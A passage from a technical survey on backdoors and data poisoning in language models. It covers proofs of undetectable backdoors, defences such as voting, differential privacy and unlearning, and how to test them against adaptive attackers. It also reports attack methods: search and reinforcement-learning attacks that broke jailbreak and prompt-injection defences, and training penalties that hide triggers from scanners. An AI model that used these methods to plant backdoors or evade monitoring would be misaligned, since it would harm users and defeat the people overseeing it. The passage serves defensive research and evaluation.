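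The attacker's 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they suggest that an attacker's dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate may be too high, because much of WMDP's cost went into writing test questions, which an attacker could avoid by collecting published papers. Truly dangerous details that nobody has published would be much harder to obtain.

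An attacker can also download a different model that already has the knowledge, so filtering one model does little to stop them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 72.4% on the same biology questions before any attack.

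## What can be proved about poisoning and backdoors

An experiment can test a defence only against known attacks, and many of the defences described so far did much worse against better attacks developed later. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The best-known proofs show that some backdoors are impossible to detect. Other proofs limit what an attacker can achieve with poisoned data, although so far they guarantee little for large language models.

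### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

Suppose a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a way to get approved by slightly changing the amount they ask for. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors of this kind are undetectable by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

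One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model, which then approves any application in which some of the digits form a valid signature of the rest. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) shows, from the security of the signature scheme, that seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help anyone alter a new one.

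An auditor who has the parameters might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also built backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who can see everything, but only in networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random. An honest company would draw each neuron's $d$ weights from the normal distribution $N(0, I_d)$, in which they are independent and all have variance 1. The dishonest company draws them from

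$$N(0,\; I_d + \theta\, v v^{\top}),$$

where $v$ is a secret direction with few non-zero entries and $\theta$ is small. The weights now vary slightly more along $v$ than along other directions. Shifting an input along $v$ makes the neurons' inputs more variable, and the company can use this to push up the model's output.

Telling the two distributions apart is known as the sparse PCA problem. Computer scientists think it is hard because a fast solution would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network of $n$ points. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the group if it is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* that most versions of this conjecture are either all true or all false.

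A similar backdoor, for networks that use cosines, relies on lattice problems being hard to solve, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. In both cases the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that checked every training step would miss the backdoor unless it also supplied or checked those numbers.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended these results to more realistic networks in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They hid backdoors in pretrained image classifiers by adding both the secret direction and random noise to the weights. The attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Their theorem compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean one, so a customer who has the original could still see that the model had been changed. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5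 percentage points, which a careful customer might notice.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for deep networks whose first layer is random and never trained. Honest and backdoored models come from almost the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell them apart. The backdoor's owner can change an input a lot while barely changing the output, which could cause a security system to miss something it should detect.

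| Construction | Models | What the auditor has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosines | One hidden layer | All parameters | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, sparse direction | One hidden layer | All parameters | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | All parameters | Sparse PCA is hard |
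| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | All parameters and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor, but lattice problems must be hard to stop others from doing the same thing |

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to language models in 2024 using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of making a program unreadable that takes a great deal of computation. But as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, even the models without a backdoor in that proof must contain obfuscated programs. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the language models people download, which don't contain such programs.

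A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change. Fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to disable a backdoor either, because anyone can rewrite a network with one extra layer so that gradient descent never changes it. A developer would probably notice, since fine-tuning wouldn't teach the model anything.

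### Attacks on the assumptions in 2026

All the assumptions in the table are unproven, and the assumption that lattice problems are hard was challenged in 2026. In August, Simon (2026) claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* to have a method that would let quantum computers solve important lattice problems quickly. Less than two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm can't work. Simon responded and revised the paper in October but had not withdrawn the result, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

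On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal Claude model. The results include quantum algorithms for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these don't break lattice-based cryptography. The cosine backdoor relies on lattices in general, so a weakness in module lattices wouldn't automatically expose it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced that their researchers found separate weaknesses, but *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports no public record of a practical break as of 5 December.

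October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, may also weaken these proofs. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a faster attack on some structured lattice problems, derived using ChatGPT, that works if a theorem from the recent preprints holds. The document describes the attack as impractical. The attack would still take longer than polynomial time, so it wouldn't contradict a theorem about polynomial-time auditors, but someone planting a backdoor might need a larger network to keep it hidden.

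No similar challenge to the planted clique conjecture seems to have appeared, so the undetectability theorems stand for now. But the cosine backdoor, though undetectable, doesn't give its owner any special power. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does.

### Attackers who can only supply data

In all these proofs, the attacker sets the weights or the random numbers. A company that publishes a model can do this, but someone who plants web pages or sells fine-tuning examples can't. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that cryptography can't give the same protection to an attacker limited to poisoned data.

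Let $V(x) = 1$ if input $x$ contains the trigger and $V(x) = 0$ otherwise. The attacker supplies a set $S$ of examples labelled according to $V$, by pairing triggered inputs with the payload and other inputs with normal answers. Training turns $S$ into a model, and $B(\text{model}, x) = 1$ if that model produces the payload on $x$. Now define

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x).$$

This procedure takes labelled examples of the trigger rule and predicts the rule's output on new inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for $V$. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and activates on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of others, $h_S$ is wrong on at most a share $\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$ of inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, poisoned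 training can't learn it either, so the backdoor won't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models did no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

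The argument is convincing, but defenders still have to get examples of the trigger, which is their hardest problem. The recipe company could easily work out the rule from 200 labelled questions about copper teapots, but it doesn't know to look for teapots. Kaneko also tried collecting examples with an existing trigger-search method, for triggers made of one or more strings that must all appear. This worked well for one or two strings, needed more data for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. Kaneko gave the search the exact payload, which a real auditor might not know.

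Kaneko's theorem covers only information that reaches the model through labels. An attacker who also controls the training can use other methods, such as the penalty that hid triggers from Khilar's weight-based search. That penalty uses the trigger directly in the training loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Draguns and colleagues went further and wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

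### Learning what the model should have answered

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, allow the attacker to change the model in any way, but ask the defender only to judge one input at a time. They define a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a normal function $f$ from some class of functions and a distribution of inputs.
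2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the normal and backdoored cases look the same.

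The defender can win by learning to predict the function's answers. They collect its answers on a small random sample of inputs, use these to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeat this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, they reject the input. A small sample will usually miss the few inputs on which the attacker changed the function, so the predictions tend to match the original function.

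How well this works depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, the chance of a wrong decision is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. With $d = 10$ and a backdoor that affects one input in 100,000, this is

$$15 \times 10 \times 0.00001 = 0.15\%.$$

No defender can do much better, because the best possible error also grows in proportion to $d\varepsilon$. A network with billions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Most backdoors affect a much larger share of inputs.

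The general method can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class. The reverse isn't true, since some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Decision trees answer by following a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject those that lead down an unusually long path. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many questions to single them out.

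But if obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small programs. It is unclear which result is the better guide to language models. The theorem about learnable classes requires an algorithm that can learn every function in the class, including those an attacker builds by hand, and the fact that language models are produced by training does not show that such an algorithm exists.

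### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Voting can also protect against poisoned training data, as Levine and Feizi showed in 2020 with a method called deep partition aggregation. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any of the others. Each poisoned example can therefore affect only one classifier and change at most one vote.

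Suppose 50 classifiers label a film review, with 40 votes for "positive", nine for "negative" and one for "neutral". The attacker does best by turning "positive" votes into "negative" ones. With $t$ poisoned examples, "positive" is sure to win as long as

$$40 - t > 9 + t, \quad\text{so}\quad t < 15.5.$$

With 15 poisoned examples the worst result is 25 to 24, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay "positive". With 16 the worst result is 24 to 25. The guarantee holds whatever the examples contain and however much the attacker knows about the defence, but it assumes that the attacker only adds examples. Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The guarantee covers only this one review, and "positive" may still be the wrong label.

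The winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes to be guaranteed against the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. That takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. If the votes split in the same proportions as in the film example, it would take a little over 800 models.

The main drawback is the low quality of each model. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 501 models would leave about 520 million for each, which at 20 tokens per parameter is the right amount for a model with only about 26 million parameters. The company would also have to run all 501 models for every answer. Voting works much better for short labels than for long texts, since two models rarely write the same paragraph. The models could vote on each token, but one close vote could change everything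 that follows.

The guarantee is probably very pessimistic. It assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a model, while in the experiments even 100 weren't enough. If each small model also took about 250 documents, an attacker would have to place more than 60,000 to control 251 of the 501 models. But nobody has tested this on such small models, and the proof guarantees only the lower number, based on one document per model.

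Voting looks more practical for fine-tuning data, because a developer could train hundreds of small additions to one base model. The proof would cover poison in the fine-tuning data but not a backdoor in the base model, which every voting model would share.

### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit the influence of each example within a single model. In the usual form of differentially private training, they cap how far any example can move the parameters at each step and then add random noise. If the guarantee has strength $\varepsilon$ for one example and we ignore the small extra term $\delta$, then for any outcome $E$

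$$P(E \text{ with } k \text{ poisoned examples}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(E \text{ without them}).$$

Suppose the outcome is that the trained model runs the attacker's command after the trigger, and clean training would produce such a model with probability one in 10,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 250 poisoned examples, poisoning can multiply that probability by at most $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, so it stays below about 0.12%. Like the voting guarantee, this holds against attackers who know the defence, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger.

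Language models have been trained with differential privacy, but the guarantees are too weak to be useful against 250 poisoned documents. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters and a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Even if each poisoned document fitted into one sequence, the guarantee would still allow 250 of them to multiply the probability of a backdoor by up to $e^{500}$. Since no probability can exceed 1, that bound rules nothing out. The noise added during training may still weaken a backdoor in practice, but only experiments could show that. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take far more noise, which would make the model worse or require much more data.

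### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning applies the same kind of inequality to deletion, comparing the updated model with a retrained one. The method that Marchant and colleagues attacked adds random noise to the training objective to hide the small errors in its quick corrections. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the developer can keep using these corrections as long as a bound $\beta$ on the remaining gradient satisfies

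$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\left(3/(2\delta)\right)}}.$$

More noise allows more deletions before a full retraining, but makes the model less accurate.

The proof works for linear models with a convex loss, which have a single best solution. A small gradient then means that the parameters are close to the ones retraining would give. In a deep network, very different sets of parameters can all have small gradients, so a small gradient doesn't show that the parameters are close to the retrained ones. There appears to be no comparable certificate for a full-size language model. Splitting the data allows exact deletion, but it has the same drawbacks as voting.

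Even a perfect certificate would cover only the poison that the developer had already found.

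## How to test a defence against attackers who adapt

No proof that a defence works covers a full-size language model, so developers have to judge most defences by attacking them. Researchers have the longest experience of doing this with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Many published defences of this kind looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them.

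### Lessons from image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the classifier's gradient. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless but left the adversarial examples in place, so the standard attacks failed to find them. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

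One of the six defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had dismissed an attack covering many more of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

They also list signs that an attack is too weak to be informative. One sign is that the attack sometimes fails even when the attacker has no limits. The same check works for poisoning and unlearning. The attack probably has a bug if a tester replaces the whole fine-tuning set with poison and the backdoor still doesn't appear, or if a tester trains an unlearned model on the forget set for as long as they like and the forgotten answers don't return.

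Developers tested hardly any defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but they tested about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used known techniques to get past all 13 of the newer defences they attacked. The developers had often tested with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

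An attack designed to test a particular defence can still pursue the wrong objective. One defence had a separate detector for each class of image, and an attacker needed to fool only the detector for the class they wanted. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the incorrect classes at once, so much of its optimisation was wasted. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. The adaptive test of DUP, described earlier, had a similar flaw, because its attack mainly targeted one of the two signals that DUP measures.

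Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Passing a fixed set of attacks is therefore only a basic check, even if those attacks were adaptive when they were new.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues applied this argument to language models in October 2025, when they attacked the 12 jailbreak and prompt-injection defences mentioned earlier. They chose from four kinds of attack:

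- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to look for tokens that make the wanted output more likely. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, with a reward for progress.
- In a search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries.
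- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, but a search attack reached 96%. An attack using reinforcement learning reached 100% against circuit breaking.

Another defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions. Knowing this method helped the attacker. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description.

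The results also depend on the model being defended. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one, depending on the defence. The static attacks never succeeded against it, even with no defence, so a static test couldn't have distinguished a useful defence from a useless one.

Human contestants did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed, however. When MELON protected one of the Gemini models, just 0.4% of submissions worked.

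### When each attempt is a training run

A contestant in that study could learn within minutes whether an attack had worked. A poisoner may have to train a model to find out. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 processor-hours to pretrain one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, so 800 attempts at that price would take

$$800 \times 15{,}600 \approx 12.5 \text{ million processor-hours}.$$

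Their longest relearning attack took 34 processor-hours. Running it 800 times would take 27,200 processor-hours, less than pretraining two models. Trial and error is therefore realistic for an attacker who has a model's parameters, but much less so for one who plants web pages.

Defenders face the same expense when they run tests. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that a proper backdoor experiment needs models trained from scratch with and without the poison, and that one training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars. They recommend studying smaller, well-defined problems. This makes sense for poisoning, but a defence that works on a small model still needs at least a few checks on larger ones, because some backdoors last longer in them.

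An attacker can often avoid most of the training. Checking whether a poisoned example passes a public filter requires none, so an attacker can try thousands of wordings and train models only on the ones that pass. The attacker in Phantom Transfer screened the poison this way before the defender ran any filters. To evade a scanner, an attacker can fine-tune a small model repeatedly or add the scanner's measurements to the training loss.

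Human attackers probably have an advantage here too, though in a different form. They are unlikely to write good poison by quick trial and error, but they can think of a kind of trigger that the defence's developers never considered. Using a type of task as the trigger defeated Microsoft's scanner without any search.

Automated scoring needs checking in both settings. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning attacker could get a high score against one defence by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence that the defence had failed. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

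### A test for each kind of defence

A useful test starts from a claim that somebody could disprove. For example, a developer might claim that a filter keeps the ASR below 5% when an attacker supplies up to 500 of 10,000 examples, knows the filter's code and can rehearse the attack 20 times on a model of the same size. The table suggests what such a claim should cover for each kind of defence.

| Defence | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may change | What the attacker may spend | Who moves last | Comparison |
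|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The code and settings, but not which examples a random check will select | A stated number of examples | Unlimited runs of the filter and a stated number of rehearsals | The attacker for new data, the developer for stored data | Models trained without the poison, and with random examples removed |
| Scanning | The code and the alarm threshold | All the parameters and training data | Repeated fine-tuning, with a scan after each attempt | The attacker, followed by a separate test of later scanners on old models | Clean models with unusual but harmless fine-tuning |
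| Backdoor removal | The method, but not the developer's random choices | All the parameters and training data | Repeated rehearsals of the removal | The developer | The same model without the backdoor, after the same removal |
| Unlearning, open weights | The method and the forgotten subject | The prompt, the activations and the parameters | Up to the cost of teaching the subject to a model that never knew it | The attacker | A model retrained without the forget set, after the same attack |

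The developer should judge a filter by the attack success rate (ASR) of the model trained on the filtered data. A filter that removes 90% of the poison may achieve nothing if the remaining 10% is enough for the attack to work. The developer should also report how much clean data the filter discards and how losing that data affects the model.

When testing a scanner, the attacker has to keep the backdoor working while hiding it, or the test will count broken backdoors as successful evasions. The model also has to remain good enough that somebody would download it. The triggers and payloads should be new to the scanner's developers in kind as well as wording. If the developers tuned the scanner on rare strings, the test should use ordinary phrases, tasks and subjects as triggers.

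After a backdoor has been removed, testers should try the original trigger and variations on it, and check that the model gives the right answer instead of a different wrong one. They should then fine-tune the model briefly on harmless data and repeat these tests, in case the removal only suppressed the backdoor. The developer may keep the planted triggers secret, but should draw new ones for every trial, because the attacker could otherwise learn them from earlier rounds.

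The comparison for unlearning separates what the model kept from what the attack taught it. Let $\theta_U$ be the unlearned model, $\theta_R$ the model retrained without the forget set, and $A$ a relearning attack. The useful quantity is

$$\text{Acc}(A(\theta_U)) - \text{Acc}(A(\theta_R)).$$

If the attack brings the unlearned model to 60% accuracy and a model retrained without the data to 50%, only the ten-point difference is evidence of leftover knowledge. When retraining takes too much compute, testers can use Deeb and Roger's method of fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and asking it about others.

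A defence needs more than one round of testing, because the developer will want to repair whatever the first attackers find, and those attackers should then test the repaired version. After several rounds, the defence may stop only those attackers. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a model's final evaluation on test data. The last round should therefore go to people who haven't taken part before, and the developer should publish their result without making further repairs.

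Independent attackers matter because developers tend to find their own defences stronger than others do. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of defences meant to stop people fine-tuning away a model's safeguards. Papers proposing such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result in tests by other teams was several hundred.

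### Why the worst result counts

Suppose the recipe company compares two filters against four kinds of trigger, and measures the ASR after training.

| Filter | Rare word | Ordinary phrase | Misspelling | Subject | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 5% | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 30% | 35% | 32.5% | 35% |

Filter A does better on average, but an attacker who knows about the filter will use a topic as the trigger and succeed 90% of the time. The average would be the right measure only if the attacker picked a trigger at random.

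Some attackers can do even better than the worst column suggests. Let $s_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds in case $i$ and 0 if it fails. For $N$ cases,

$$\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_a s_i(a).$$

A defence can be scored by the success rate of the best single attack, or by the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues recommend the second method for image classifiers. If three attacks each succeed in 40 of 100 cases, and at least one succeeds in 85, the two scores are 40% and 85%. The higher score fits an attacker who has an open-weight model and can try all three attacks. An attacker who has one chance to plant poison before a web crawl must commit to a single attack, so 40% is the better estimate.

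Picking the highest result also exaggerates the danger when the measurements are noisy. Suppose 40 versions of an attack all have a true ASR of 10%, and the tester tries each on 100 cases. The best of the 40 will typically show about 17% by luck. The tester should choose the strongest version on one set of cases and measure its ASR on a separate set.

### What 13 clean models can show

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is $f$, and the 13 are a random sample of the models that people will scan, the chance of seeing no false alarms is $(1-f)^{13}$. This chance falls below 5% only when

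$$f > 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.206.$$

At 95% confidence, the result rules out false-alarm rates above about 21%, but not lower ones. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to test 299 clean models and get no false alarms.

The difference matters because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a download site has a backdoor. At a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, a scan of 1,000 models would flag about 206 clean ones and, at best, the backdoored one. At 1%, it would flag about ten clean ones, which a team could examine by hand.

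The calculation also assumes independent cases. A tester would learn less from 13 fine-tunes of the same base model than from 13 unrelated models. The scanner's detection rate has the same problem, because 41 models with the same trigger and payload are closer to 41 trials of one attack than to a sample of 41 attacks.

### Benchmarks

BackdoorLLM is a public benchmark of ready-made backdoor attacks. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) used it to test a defence for LoRA adapters, add-ons that people download for a model they already trust. The defence looks for unusually concentrated spikes of activity inside the adapter and rejects the prompts that cause them. Across 75 backdoored adapters from five model families, it rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs.

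A shared set of attacks makes defences much easier to compare, but it is still a static test. An attacker who had read about LoRAScan could train the adapter with a penalty for such spikes, much as Khilar hid triggers from a search of the weights. We can't use LoRAScan's score on the ready-made attacks to predict how well it would work against this attacker.

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, comes closer to testing against an adaptive attacker. It attacks open-weight models in nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning, and tries 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It reports the worst result alongside averages. Models are scored from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they comply with harmful requests, with higher scores being worse. Each of the 21 models in the main test, including five with added defences, had a worst score above 0.74.

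The benchmark counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Without this limit, one attack made Qwen3-8B look very harmful but cut its general score from 59% to 18%, so the model might have been little use to a criminal. Defences need the same check. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but before any attack the protected model scored about 18% on the general test, while the unprotected one scored 45%.

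Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, so their scores don't show whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge. They also adjusted existing attacks across 40 settings rather than inventing new ones. Failing their test clearly shows that a defence is weak, but a defence that passes still needs testing by attackers who have studied it.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) is an unlearning benchmark with 23 methods and 11 measures, including comparisons with a retrained model. In one test, the model must forget the examples it has learned best, which is harder than forgetting a random sample. Another test removes poisoned examples, and the methods' success varied greatly with the type of poison. The experiments used image classifiers, and the poison was not designed to survive unlearning.

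### Fine-tuning as a test of what prompts might find

Testers usually look for hidden knowledge by trying prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with tampering, which changes the model itself. The team made 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, added one that was already published, and attacked all 65 with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for some of the methods, along with a pre-attack score for conversation quality.

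| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A tester who tried only these prompts would conclude that circuit breaking had removed nearly all the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back within 16 steps. Some of the training text came from the same collection of biology papers that the models had unlearned, so an attack could have taught them new facts. However, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, far too large a gain to come from new learning. TAR was the most resistant method, though the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

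The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. A company that offers a model only through a service can therefore fine-tune its own copy to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover. All 65 were versions of one model, so the pattern may not hold for others. The estimate can also be too cautious, since fine-tuning may recover some knowledge that no prompt could.

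### Blind audits

Che and colleagues also tested the models with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The co-authors at the institute knew how the attack worked, but the other co-authors, who were responsible for the defences, had no access to it. Keeping the attack secret prevents developers from tuning a defence to the test, even unintentionally. But the attack wasn't adaptive, because the team used the same general approach on every model.

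In a stronger design, one team would receive a scanner and build backdoored models to evade it. A third party would mix these with clean models and give them all to the scanner's developers, without saying how many had backdoors. The developers would have to commit to their answers before learning which models were backdoored.

Such an audit needs to be large to show that a scanner is accurate enough for a download site. A small one can show only that the scanner detects something. If five of ten models have backdoors and the developers identify all five without a false alarm, luck is an unlikely explanation, because even if they had known to pick five, a random guess would be right only one time in 252. But with only five clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

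### Attackers with unlimited resources

One objection to testing with no limits on the attacker is that every defence for an open-weight model would fail, so the results would not help a developer choose between them.

Nasr and colleagues allow attacks a large amount of computing because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computing, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. Athalye and colleagues similarly write that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness.

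The better response to the objection is to report what an attack costs. If one attempt costs $c(a,d)$ and succeeds with probability $p(a,d)$, an attacker who can keep trying will spend on average

$$C(d) = \min_a \frac{c(a,d)}{p(a,d)}$$

to beat defence $d$, assuming that attempts are independent. A defence that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 5% raises the expected number of attempts from two to 20. This hardly matters if an attempt is a prompt that costs a cent, but it could stop an attacker who needs a new pretraining run each time.

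In Nasr and colleagues' results, PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections, made the search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro only modestly harder. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 71%, and the median number of queries in successful attacks rose from 13 to 46, which is still trivial for an attacker. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%, so the defence probably hurt its users more than its attackers.

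A test should limit the attacker only in ways that real attackers are limited. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against this attack, the defence Booster with tuned settings cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of the defence brought the score below 0.82. The weaker test could be reasonable for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company can limit the number of steps and screen the data. It provides little evidence about how well the defence would protect a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't enforce those limits there.

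For an open-weight model, the effort needed to restore the removed knowledge also has to be compared with that of downloading another model that already has it. Only one attacker has to restore the knowledge, because once they publish the result, everyone else can download it.
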